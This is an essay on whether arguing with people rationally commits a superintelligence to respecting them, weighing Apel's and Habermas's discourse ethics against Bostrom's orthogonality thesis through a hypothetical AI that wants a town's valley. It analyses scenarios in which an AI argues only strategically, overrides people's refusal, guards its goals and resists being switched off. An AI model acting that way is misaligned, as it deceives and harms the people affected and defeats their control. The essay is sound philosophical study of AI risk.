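# Would a superintelligence that argues with humans be bound to respect them?

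## What is the dispute about?

Discourse ethics is a moral theory that the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed from the late 1960s onwards. They held that anyone who argues seriously with other people has already accepted norms of equal respect towards them, and cannot deny those norms without contradicting the act of arguing. In the literature on the risks of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If Apel and Habermas are right about every reasoner, including machines, then a superintelligence that argued with people could not consistently treat them however it liked, and Bostrom's thesis would be harder to defend.

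Suppose that a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, asks a town to give up its whole valley, including the houses, the farms and the cemetery. At a series of public meetings, it explains why it wants the land and answers every objection. When a farmer asks where she would go, it gives her a detailed proposal. When a schoolteacher disputes its figures on flooding, it checks them, finds that he is right about one, and corrects it. When a man whose parents are buried in the cemetery says that no reason could be good enough, it responds to that objection too. It doesn't use force, and nobody hears a threat. After some weeks, the town votes against giving up the land.

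The dispute is about whether the system, by arguing like this, has bound itself to leave the town alone. A follower of Apel and Habermas has grounds for thinking it has, because it seems incoherent to ask people for their agreement and answer their reasons one by one while holding that their agreement and reasons count for nothing. A follower of Bostrom would ask what the system's ultimate goals are, and would not treat the quality of its arguments as evidence about them.

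### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at finding and taking effective means to one's goals, whatever they are. This includes prediction and planning but not wisdom or kindness. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The system in the town hall probably wants the valley as a means to another goal, which may itself serve a further one, and the chain ends at a final goal.

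Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His basic reason is that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. He allows for a few weak constraints. A very simple system might lack the memory for very complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom adds that engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence might still find it hard to give it the final goal they chose.

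His examples of possible final goals are deliberately odd: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimals of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. He points out that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, and that a member of a social species might also care about its reputation or resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

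The thesis matters to the case for catastrophic risk because it removes a common reassurance. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) remarks that we tend to expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence, but if intelligence is only means-end reasoning, nothing guarantees that they will. Bostrom adds a second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence. A machine that cared only about the decimals of pi would have nothing against the town, but it would still have a use for the valley as a place to put computers. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more decimals, but it would stop at once if it came to expect more from destroying humanity.

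Bostrom allows that designers might, through deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare. But they could not count on its intelligence to make it do so. If discourse ethics holds for machines, it would restore some of the lost reassurance.

### What Apel and Habermas hoped to show

Apel (1922–2017) held a chair of philosophy at Frankfurt from 1972 to 1990 (Academia Europaea, *Karl-Otto Apel*; Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Apel, Karl-Otto (1922–)*, 2001). He presented the initial idea for the theory in 1967, in a lecture in Gothenburg and Bergen on the communication community and the foundations of ethics (Katholische Akademie in Berlin, *Nachruf Karl Otto Apel*, 2019). Kant had asked what must be true of human consciousness for knowledge to be possible. Apel asked the question about language and communication instead (Philosophy Now, *Karl Otto Apel*),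 and thought the answer included an ethical principle. His colleague Habermas published his own version from 1983 onwards, in essays that appeared in English as *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990). Habermas died on 14 March 2026, aged 96 (Moulson, *Influential German philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*, Associated Press, 2026).

Both men were arguing against the moral sceptic, who says that moral claims are only preferences or habits and that reasons cannot settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes Habermas's aim as a defence of morality on grounds that even this sceptic must accept. The sceptic argues, so if arguing already involves accepting some norms, he has accepted them too, and no one needs to appeal to his conscience or upbringing.

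Apel and Habermas's theory bears on superintelligence more directly than most moral philosophy does. An appeal to sympathy fails with a machine that has none, and so does an appeal to the social instincts that Bostrom says an artificial mind may lack. Their theory seems to require only that the other party argue, and the system in the town hall argues rather well.

Bostrom did not debate Apel or Habermas on this question. His paper mentions neither of them, and they developed their theory for human speakers decades before he wrote it. Applying that theory to a superintelligence extends their argument, and the extension may fail for reasons that would not be a problem in the human case.

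### Performative contradiction

The argument relies on the idea of a performative contradiction, a clash between what a speaker asserts and what the act of asserting it presupposes. The classic example is "I do not exist". Someone has to exist to say it, so saying it shows it to be false.

Apel and Habermas credited the idea to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who had used it to interpret Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"* (1972), a short note in *Mind*, records that Hintikka called such sentences self-defeating. In *The cartesian cogito, epistemic logic and neuroscience*, Hintikka (1989) drew a parallel with Mark Twain, who declared the rumours of his death exaggerated. Anything Twain said would have refuted the rumours, because he had to be alive to say it.

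A logical contradiction, by contrast, holds between two statements that cannot both be true, such as "The town has a cemetery" and "The town has no cemetery", whoever says them and even if nobody does. "I do not exist" describes a possible state of affairs. The farmer did not exist two hundred years ago, and one day her neighbours will be able to say truthfully that she no longer does. But she cannot truthfully say it of herself. She can avoid the problem with "I am not speaking" more easily, by writing it down.

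So far these examples only reveal facts about the speaker, that she exists or that she is talking. To bear on ethics, the act of speaking has to reveal a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that comes closer, the sentence known as Moore's paradox, "It is raining but I don't believe it". Both halves can be true, since people often fail to notice rain, and saying the sentence does not make it false. But a person who asserts something normally presents it as what she believes, and this speaker then denies believing it, which conflicts with a rule of asserting.

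Discourse ethics needs contradictions of this kind, but with a norm of equal respect instead of the norm of sincerity. In the town hall, an example would be "I am giving you these reasons so that you can judge for yourselves, and your judgement counts for nothing". That sounds wrong, but it is much less clear how far the wrongness extends, or whether it extends beyond the conversation at all.

It is also unclear how much a performative contradiction can prove. Apel thought it could supply an "ultimate" justification for a minimal ethics. Habermas came to think that the test only identifies the rules speakers rely on, and does not justify them. His caution seems reasonable because, although the farmer's speaking shows that she exists, relying on a norm does not make it correct.

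### Two senses of "bound"

Suppose the argument succeeds anyway, and the system has accepted some norm of respect by arguing with the town. The norm could then "bind" it in either of two senses. The system is *rationally committed* to the norm if rejecting the norm would be inconsistent. It is *motivated* by the norm if the norm in fact moves it to act. People are often committed to a norm without being motivated by it. A man who admits that he borrowed money and that borrowers ought to repay is inconsistent if he keeps the money, but he can still keep it.

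The gap between belief and action may be wider in a machine. Bostrom cites Hume's view that beliefs, including beliefs about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. This view supports the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Bostrom argues that even if beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves, an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them. The system might then follow every step of Apel's reasoning, find no mistake in it, and still take the valley.

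A superintelligence might tolerate an inconsistency in its own thinking. Bostrom gives an example that supports this, although he does not apply it to morality. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Yet an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that does not bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are. Bostrom concludes that an agent has no strong general reason, from the standpoint of getting what it wants, to remove every incoherence of this sort. A superintelligence might likewise lose little or nothing by living with a performative contradiction, even if the schoolteacher catches it in one.

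"Respect" also has two meanings here. Respect *in argument* means letting everyone speak, question and object on equal terms, without threats. Respect *in action* means letting other people's interests and consent limit what one does to them. The system has shown the town a great deal of respect in argument by hearing everybody out and correcting its flood figures. Whether it respects the town in action depends on what it does after the vote.

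The answer to "Is it bound to respect them?" therefore depends on what "bound" and "respect" mean. The system might be committed to hearing the farmer out but not to sparing her farm. It might be committed to sparing the farm but not motivated to do so. Or it might be motivated to spare the farm without being committed to it, because its designers gave it a liking for farmers. In that case she would owe her safety to the designers, not to Apel's or Habermas's arguments. The town needs a system that is motivated to respect it in action. A performative contradiction, if it establishes anything, most directly establishes a commitment to respect people in argument. An argument that the town is safe would also have to show that this commitment extends to action and that the system is motivated to keep it.

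Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have three obvious replies. The system could give the townspeople reasons only because reasons work on them. It could have no need to argue with humans, in which case a theory about what arguers accept would not apply to its dealings with them. Or it could follow every rule of discussion in the town hall and still clear the valley the next morning. A separate question is whether the answer changes if the system cannot get or use the land without the cooperation of enough people.

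## How is respect supposed to follow from arguing?

Apel and Habermas start from an ordinary assertion. Suppose the system tells the public meeting that the river will flood the lower farms within thirty years. In doing so, it makes what Habermas calls a validity claim, which is a claim that what the speaker says is true, sincere or morally right, and that the speaker could defend it with reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas thinks that every utterance makes all three kinds of claim at once, and that a listener can reject it on any of these grounds. The schoolteacher might reply that the river won't flood, that the system doesn't believe its own forecast, or that it shouldn't frighten people at a public meeting.

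A speaker who raises a validity claim promises, usually without saying so, to give good reasons if someone asks for them, and the listener is free to answer yes or no. Dorschel pointed out that people can also reject an utterance for its volume or style, so it is unclear why there should be exactly three grounds for rejection. Heath suspects that only the claim to truth is essential to what an utterance means. The derivation of respect from arguing can survive both objections, since a claim to truth already includes a promise of reasons. But if Heath is right, a later step is harder to defend. Habermas needs the commitments people make in speaking to carry over into what they do next, and a true statement about a river doesn't obviously commit anyone to doing anything.

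The system owes reasons to people outside the room as well as those in it. If the forecast is true, it is true for the farmer, the mayor and people in the next valley who never came to the meeting. Kettner (2017) observes in *Argumentative Discourse*, a sympathetic reconstruction of Apel's theory, that it would be odd to believe that the earth is flat and add that this is so only for us. An objection to such a claim therefore counts no matter who makes it, and the system can't dismiss the schoolteacher's objection just because he is a schoolteacher. Apel says that every serious arguer presupposes an *ideal communication community*, an unlimited community of equal arguers, although no actual meeting has ever matched it.

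The argument must also explain why these arguers have to be equals. If the system threatened to cut off the town's electricity and the schoolteacher stopped objecting, his objection would still be as good as it was before. Kettner says more generally that a change in someone's assessment of a reason doesn't count as a revision if it results from a threat, chance or forgetting something. He adds that if arguers dropped the rule that they take other people as seriously as themselves when judging reasons, they could make any conflict of reasons disappear by discounting whoever had raised it, and there would be no point in arguing.

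So anyone who argues seems to have accepted some *symmetry norms*, rules that let every participant speak, question and object on equal terms, free of coercion. Someone who argues against these norms relies on them in doing so, which is a performative contradiction.

### The rules of discourse

Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for conversation in which people try to settle a disputed claim by giving reasons. They can turn to it when one of the shared assumptions they usually rely on breaks down. He sorts the rules of discourse into three levels. The lowest contains rules of logic and consistent meaning. The second requires sincerity and accountability, so a participant should assert only what she believes, and should justify it on request or explain why she won't. The highest is meant to keep out coercion and inequality, so that people yield only to what Habermas calls the "unforced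 force of the better argument".

For this highest level he borrowed a list from Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion to keep a speaker from exercising these rights.

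The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the list as a sample, and Habermas never gave a complete one. He thought people could identify such rules by looking for performative contradictions. "We convinced the farmers by threatening them" is a fair test of the third rule. Threats can make farmers sign or keep quiet, but calling that "convincing" misuses the word.

The permission to express needs is harder to justify in this way. In a dispute about whether the river will flood, it isn't obvious why the farmer's need for a home should come up. Her need becomes relevant when the question is whether the town *should* give up the valley, because the answer depends partly on what the loss would mean for her. Even so, the rule entitles her only to mention her needs.

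### From the rules to a moral principle

Habermas wanted a test for moral norms, not just good manners in debate. His test is the principle of universalization, usually written (U). It says that a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would probably have for everyone's interests, and prefers these to the known alternatives. Under the norm "Whoever can make the most productive use of land may take it", the farmer would lose her home. The system might be content with that norm, but it fails the test unless the farmer could also accept the result.

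In his introduction to Habermas (1990), *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, Thomas McCarthy compares (U) with Kant's categorical imperative. Kant had each person ask, alone, whether she could will a rule for everyone. Habermas has the people affected discuss the question together, each trying to see the norm from everyone else's position. McCarthy stresses that this discussion has to take place, and that a theorist can't replace it by working through the arguments in his head. On Habermas's view, then, a superintelligence would have to hold the meeting even if it could model every resident and predict every objection beforehand.

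In 1983, Habermas proposed to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and what he called a weak idea of normative justification, roughly an understanding of what it is to justify a norm to somebody. The thought seems to be that when someone tries to justify a norm to people who are free to object and voice their needs, they will accept it only if they can live with what it does to them. He then inferred from (U) a discourse principle, (D), on which the only valid norms are those that meet, or could meet, with the approval of all affected as participants in a practical discourse. In the 1990s he reversed the order and inferred (U) from a more general version of (D). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he never made the relation between the two principles clear.

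Habermas also came to deny that a performative contradiction could establish (U), and held that no substantive moral norms follow directly from the rules of discourse. If he is right, catching the system in a contradiction would establish rules of discussion at most. Deriving (U) also requires the premise about justifying norms, and a system that gave flood forecasts but never offered to justify a norm would give no reason to think it had accepted that premise.

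Apel's argument has a similar gap. His basic norm requires the communication community to concern itself with all human needs that people can reconcile with others' needs by argument. Kettner, in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, notes that Apel reached this norm with the help of the substantial moral assumption that one should not unnecessarily sacrifice an individual human interest. The farmer would welcome that assumption, but it isn't a rule of argument.

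Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian economist who wrote his doctorate under Habermas, reached a quite different conclusion from the same starting point. He argues that people have to use their own bodies to argue, that they therefore presuppose a right to control their bodies, and that rights to private property follow. Some of the moral content in these derivations probably comes from premises other than the act of arguing.

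### Apel's test sentence

Apel's most direct attempt to refute the sceptic is in "Is the Ethics of the Ideal Communication Community a Utopia?", reprinted in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr 1990). He gives three sentences that he thinks are self-defeating. One adds "I hereby assert" to the familiar "I do not exist". In another, the speaker asserts something as true and adds that, in principle, one cannot expect agreement about it. In the third, which matters most for ethics, the speaker asserts as true that he is "not obliged in principle to recognize all possible members" of the unlimited community of arguers as having equal rights.

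The sentence about agreement helps explain the one about rights. Apel thinks that to call something true is to claim that everyone who considered the reasons properly would come to agree. Suppose the system tells the farmer, "It is true that I need not recognize you as an equal in argument." It is then claiming that she too would agree if she considered the reasons properly, and so it submits the claim to her judgement. But it is also claiming that it need not give her judgement equal standing. If it ignores her objections, it has no grounds for saying that the claim would survive them.

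The system could, however, choose to answer her. A man who says he has no obligation to tip doesn't contradict himself by tipping. The system might say that it answers the farmer because objections help it find errors, as the schoolteacher's did, and that it owes her nothing in return. Similarly, an engineer takes every reading of a pressure gauge seriously without granting the gauge any rights.

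To block this reply, Apel needs the premise that anyone who relies on a person's objections to find out what is true has already granted that person the right to make them. It isn't enough that the objections are useful. The stronger premise has some plausibility. An engineer gets data from a gauge but doesn't ask it whether his reasons are good. The system does ask the farmer this, and if it sincerely wants her answer, it treats her as a judge of its reasons. So Apel's case against the test sentence is strongest when the speaker really wants to know whether the listener agrees.

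Apel also has to explain why the presupposition needs no further proof. The philosopher Hans Albert had argued that every attempt at a final justification either requires an endless series of reasons, goes in a circle, or stops at a dogma. Apel replies that this holds only if justifying a claim means deriving it from something else. He admits that nobody can derive the norms of argument without circularity, because the derivation would be an argument that relies on them. But he takes the circle as evidence that the norms are unavoidable. Similarly, someone who asks for proof that sentences can have meaning already relies on their having meaning to ask the question.

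According to Kettner's *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, a claim has an ultimate justification in Apel's sense if arguing against it involves a performative contradiction and deducing it from premises would beg the question. Gethmann and Hegselmann objected that Apel had still not justified the principle that one should avoid such contradictions. Apel answered that they were again asking for a derivation, and that anyone who seriously argues the point already relies on the principle. His answer may be right, but it only works against an opponent who keeps arguing.

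### Ultimate justification or no known alternative

Habermas thought an ultimate justification of this kind was impossible, according to *Normativität und Geschichte* (Rapic 2019), a study of the debate between the two men. His own claim rests partly on facts about human societies. People coordinate their lives through language, and nothing else could do the same job. Using language involves raising validity claims, and when people dispute these claims, they have to fall back on the rules of discourse. People in modern societies therefore have no feasible alternative to presupposing these rules.

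This is a weaker kind of necessity. Societies might have been different, and Habermas might have described the rules wrongly. McCarthy defends the approach by comparing it with natural science, whose claims are universal but fallible. Apel objects, in a note to the essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr, that a sceptic could accept all of this as a mere fact about human beings and deny that it binds him.

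A superintelligence could raise that objection on better grounds than any human sceptic. Habermas wrote about how "the species of talking animals" sustains itself, and a machine doesn't belong to that species. It might coordinate with copies of itself by exchanging data, without doing anything Habermas would recognize as giving and asking for reasons. His version of the argument is easier to defend than Apel's as applied to humans, but extending it to machines would require new evidence about machines. Apel's version, if it works at all, would extend to them without such evidence.

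### Kettner's repairs

Kettner thinks Apel's argument can work, but only after repairs to four of its concepts: discourse, validity claims, performative self-contradiction and the community of communication. He complains that Apel and Habermas say surprisingly little about how people actually settle claims by arguing.

Kettner's main repair is to define discourse by its aim. People argue for many purposes, including to insult each other and to keep the upper hand. In discourse, as he defines it, they aim to reach a consensus, based on reasons, about the merits of claims they disagree about. Discourse can succeed without unanimity. The man whose parents are buried in the cemetery may never agree with the system about the valley, but if both come to see exactly where their reasons differ, Kettner counts that as a success too.

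The other repairs follow from this one. The basic validity claim becomes a claim that some reason is a good one. The community of communication now stands for the point that a valid claim holds beyond the people who already accept it. A performative self-contradiction becomes a clash between what a speaker claims and the aim of discourse. Kettner's best example is a speaker who claims that giving reasons is just a power game for winning people over. A listener asks why she should believe that. If he is right, any reason he gives her is another move in the game, so she can't take him to be convincing her by reasons. Kettner concludes that a speaker who holds on to such a claim has dropped out of the discussion.

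These repairs make the argument more plausible but narrower. If discourse requires the aim of settling claims by reasons, then someone who argues with another aim isn't engaged in discourse, and he can hold his listeners in contempt without contradicting himself.

Kettner also considers an objection associated with the philosopher Barry Stroud, that something we cannot avoid accepting may still not be true. Kettner replies that a claim's validity consists only in what arguers can establish together by reasons. If doubting a norm already relies on that norm, he sees no gap between "we must accept it" and "it is valid". But this reply depends on his theory of validity. Someone who thinks moral truths hold independently of what any arguers could establish will reject that theory, and so will a sceptic who thinks there are no moral truths.

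### The argument for a superintelligence

With these repairs, the argument about the town and its valley runs as follows. Apel and Habermas did not write it in this form, and its final premise goes beyond what Kettner is willing to derive from argument alone.

1. The superintelligence argues with people. *(The reply that it has no need to argue with humans attacks this premise.)*
2. It argues seriously, with the aim of settling by reasons which claims hold. *(The reply that it could argue only as a means attacks this premise.)*
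3. Whoever argues seriously raises validity claims and thereby promises reasons for them.
4. Whoever promises such reasons owes them to everyone able to object, and people are able to object.
5. Whoever owes reasons to others in this way relies on the symmetry norms towards them, and cannot deny those norms in argument without a performative contradiction.
6. Whoever cannot deny a norm in argument without a performative contradiction is rationally committed to it.
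7. Whoever is rationally committed to the symmetry norms towards others is also rationally committed to respecting them in action. *(The reply that it could be fair in argument and ruthless in action attacks this premise.)*

Therefore, the superintelligence is rationally committed to respecting people in action.

Premise 2 draws on Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action. In communicative action, one seeks an agreement that others could accept for good reasons, while in strategic action, one tries to influence them towards one's own ends, with or without deception. The system's speeches at the town hall might sound the same in either case.

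None of the premises depends on anyone being human. They describe the superintelligence as something that argues and the townspeople as beings who can object. Kettner likewise extends the norms to all persons who respond to reasons and could be connected with one another through argument. If the premises are true, they would cover a machine or an alien that argues as well as a farmer who does.

On Kettner's account, a superintelligence's greater intelligence would not by itself entitle it to stop listening to the farmer, even if it thought her too far beneath it to count as an equal. Kettner says that arguers must credit each other with the general rational capacities needed to argue, which amount to a sufficient command of language and elementary logic, and the farmer has both. He also allows experts to leave other people out of a specialized discussion only if they can give reasons for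 doing so that the excluded people could accept.

The word used in the conclusion is "committed", and Apel would not have claimed more. Some of his critics argued that people still have to decide for or against reason, whatever philosophers prove. Apel accepted that people have to decide whether to follow the norm of reason, but denied that their decision affects whether the norm is valid.

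## If the argument worked, would it refute the orthogonality thesis?

Suppose the argument's premises are all true, so a superintelligence that argues with the town is rationally committed to respecting it in action. If it clears the valley anyway, it is being inconsistent. But the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and inconsistent agents are possible, since people are often inconsistent. To refute the thesis, a follower of Apel would need the further premise that a superintelligence couldn't be inconsistent in this way.

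Bostrom rejects a premise of this kind in *The Superintelligent Will*. He supposes for the sake of argument that objective moral facts exist, and that any fully rational agent would grasp them and necessarily be moved to act on them. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, he says, because an agent with impeccable instrumental rationality might lack some other faculty that full rationality requires, or one needed to understand the moral facts completely.

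His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains in the usual way, except those he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, knowing exactly how much it will hurt. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

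The system in the town hall could have a similar defect. Perhaps it can't see that its speeches commit it to sparing the farm, or it sees this and takes the farm anyway. Either way, it can still work out how many bulldozers it needs. If the argument is sound, we could fairly call the system irrational, but we couldn't infer from that how skilled it is at getting the valley.

### Is the thesis true by definition?

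This defence may look like a trick, because if "intelligence" just means skill at achieving goals, it seems that no discovery about morality could count against the thesis.

The suspicion is partly right. Bostrom's definition does protect his thesis from Apel's argument, since a result about full rationality can't contradict a thesis about instrumental rationality. But instrumental rationality is what the farmer has reason to fear. If the system sends bulldozers, it will do so because it is good at planning, and she will be in the same danger whether or not philosophers call it rational.

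The thesis could also turn out to be false under Bostrom's own definition. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, explains that an opponent would have to show that some problem-solving abilities can't be had, or can't be learned, without certain final goals. If nothing could learn to forecast floods or negotiate contracts without coming to care about people for their own sake, a ruthless superintelligence would be impossible, however anyone defined the word. Apel and Habermas never tried to show this. They come closest with Apel's idea that a claim to truth must be justified to everyone able to object, which suggests that a system that ignored objections would end up with worse beliefs. That may well be true, but it only gives the system a reason to listen to the schoolteacher when he might be right about the floods, and a system that wants accurate forecasts as a means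 to getting the valley already has that reason.

Some kinds of irrationality do make an agent worse at planning, and Parfit's man may be an example. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom holds that intelligent agents will usually protect their final goals from change. Petersen argues that, by that standard, Hortense is also bad at instrumental reasoning.

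The system in the town hall doesn't have Hortense's problem, because it wants the valley before, during and after the meetings, and no later version of it will try to cancel the bulldozers. What it does contradicts what its arguing presupposes, but neither interferes with its plan. To show that this contradiction damages its planning, Apel's followers would need an argument like Street's, and none of the premises provides one.

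Apel's own position is also compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Apel concedes that people still have to decide whether to follow the norm. This doesn't weaken a theory of what they ought to do, but it means that he made no prediction about how arguers will behave. Someone who agrees with him can believe that the system ought to spare the valley, and that a system could know this and still take it.

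### Minds that the argument would not move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, made a more general claim in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He argued that no argument could persuade every possible mind. He reasoned that a mind accepting an argument is a physical system that receives an input and changes its state, and that for any such system, one can describe another that responds differently to the same input. So there could be a machine that follows Apel's argument to the conclusion that it must leave the valley alone and still orders the valley bulldozed.

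Yudkowsky's point seems right but adds little here. Apel had already conceded that people can disregard his proof, and a tape recorder is unaffected by it too. The question is whether a system that disregards the proof could also be superintelligent. If ignoring a valid proof were always a symptom of a wider inability to reason, Yudkowsky's machine would also be bad at planning.

Stuart Armstrong (2012) addresses this gap in *General purpose intelligence*. He defends a slightly restricted thesis, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't too complex to use (its description would fill five planets, for example) and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence (as "I want to be an idiot" does). Armstrong then spells out what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. If no highly intelligent agent could have the goal of acquiring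 the valley whatever the residents say, then no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist. A human society that spent a million years and huge resources trying to build one would fail, and no pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one.

He also describes how someone could build such a system. An oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, including questions about what a given plan would lead to, is connected to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to get the valley. The machine uses the oracle to predict how each possible plan would turn out, then carries out the best one. The combination would plan as well as a superintelligence, and its goal would come entirely from the less intelligent part. A follower of Apel might object that the oracle makes assertions and so takes on an arguer's commitments. But unless those commitments somehow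 stopped the oracle from answering accurately, the town would still lose the valley.

Armstrong has another argument against the idea that all superintelligences would converge on a small set of goals. People who wanted the valley, and who suspected that their machine might drift towards morality, would do everything they could to prevent that drift. Convergence would therefore have to happen despite their efforts.

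These arguments make orthogonality hard to deny, but they don't prove it. Armstrong's purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run but that is supposed to work equally well for any goal. A reader pointed out that AIXI, as its inventor defined it, can only pursue goals about its own sensory input, and Armstrong accepted the correction.

Another reader, whose objection is closer to discourse ethics, suggested that a machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead it to one particular goal. Armstrong answered that he had meant to show this was very unlikely, not impossible. The reader suggested that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, so a philosophically able machine might give up an arbitrary goal. Someone else replied that avoiding arbitrary *beliefs* helps a machine achieve its goals, but abandoning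 an arbitrary *goal* usually doesn't. This reply seems right about a machine with a definite goal, but less convincing about one whose goals are still vague.

### Could it reason its way to a better goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The claim that it could have any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which takes its goals as given. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but deny that the two can be combined, because a generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them.

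Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult playing chess with a young child. The adult may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A chess program can't step back from the game like this. Yet in the usual stories about risk, the machine does step back, and realizes that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it would win more often if it killed everyone. Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. They find it arbitrary that in such stories it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but apparently couldn't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

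Discourse ethics could supply one of the missing thoughts. A system that can consider bribing the farmer can presumably also consider what it is doing when it asks for her agreement, and it might arrive at Apel's conclusion. Müller and Cannon don't discuss Apel or say which ethical view the machine would reach. They even mention some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, although they don't advocate it.

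Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies by considering how a superintelligence might fail to correct its goals. He argues that it would be able to reflect on them, since otherwise it wouldn't be superintelligent. It also couldn't revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones, because on his view a machine's goals are what it acts to achieve. It might never reflect on its final goal, and Häggström leaves open how often it would. His main answer concerns a superintelligence that does reflect on its final goal.

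To decide whether another goal would be better, the machine needs a standard of "better", and it still has its old goal when it decides. A machine that wants paperclips and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead will therefore ask which choice leads to more paperclips. In most situations the answer is to keep wanting paperclips. Häggström describes some rather special exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. The machine agrees because changing its goal leads to more paperclips.

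Häggström also answers the complaint about missing thoughts. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, but its conclusion would depend on whether that is true, because higher intelligence makes it harder to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad as long as it doesn't reduce the number of wins. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, since it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

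This is a good answer to the hope that reflection alone would improve a machine's goals, but Häggström admits that part of his case is circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view, Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That reply assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he was defending. He also concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if three things were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

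Discourse ethics could supply at most part of what a refutation needs. Apel's basic norm might serve as an objective moral truth, since he holds that it is valid whatever anyone decides. Arguers can also discover it by reflecting on what they are doing. But on Apel's account, following the norm takes a further decision, so an agent could learn it and not act on it.

### Learning what to want

Petersen doubts that a superintelligence with a complex goal would start out knowing exactly what that goal is, as Häggström's machine does. He argues from a point Bostrom accepts, that nobody can fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether to count staples, clips twenty nanometres long, or clips with no paper left to hold. The machine would have to learn what its goal is, and Petersen argues that learning a final goal means reasoning about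 it.

Petersen has to explain how a machine could revise its final goal. If it does so by some deeper standard, that standard looks like its real final goal, and if it has no such standard, the change looks arbitrary. Petersen uses coherence as the standard. The machine adjusts its vague goal, its beliefs and its plans until they fit together, and the demand that they fit is too formal to count as a goal itself. He doesn't think that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had pointed out that a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible could be thoroughly coherent.

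Petersen therefore adds some beliefs about identity that he expects any superintelligence to have. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so a machine that plans ahead will find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal. It will see its successors as carrying on its project. By the same reasoning, it will see itself as carrying on its designers' project, and will look to their intentions to find out what its goal is. The designers presumably wanted *useful* paperclips. Their goals grew out of other people's goals, with no sharp lines there either. So the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

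The result looks a little like Habermas's principle (U), except that Petersen's machine could reach it without any actual discussion. The doubtful step is the one from the designers' goals to everyone else's, because a blurred boundary between two people's goals doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to serve both. Suppose the engineer who built the town's system grew up next door to the farmer and picked up some of her ideas about land. The system might study the farmer's hopes as evidence of what the engineer wanted from it, and otherwise ignore them.

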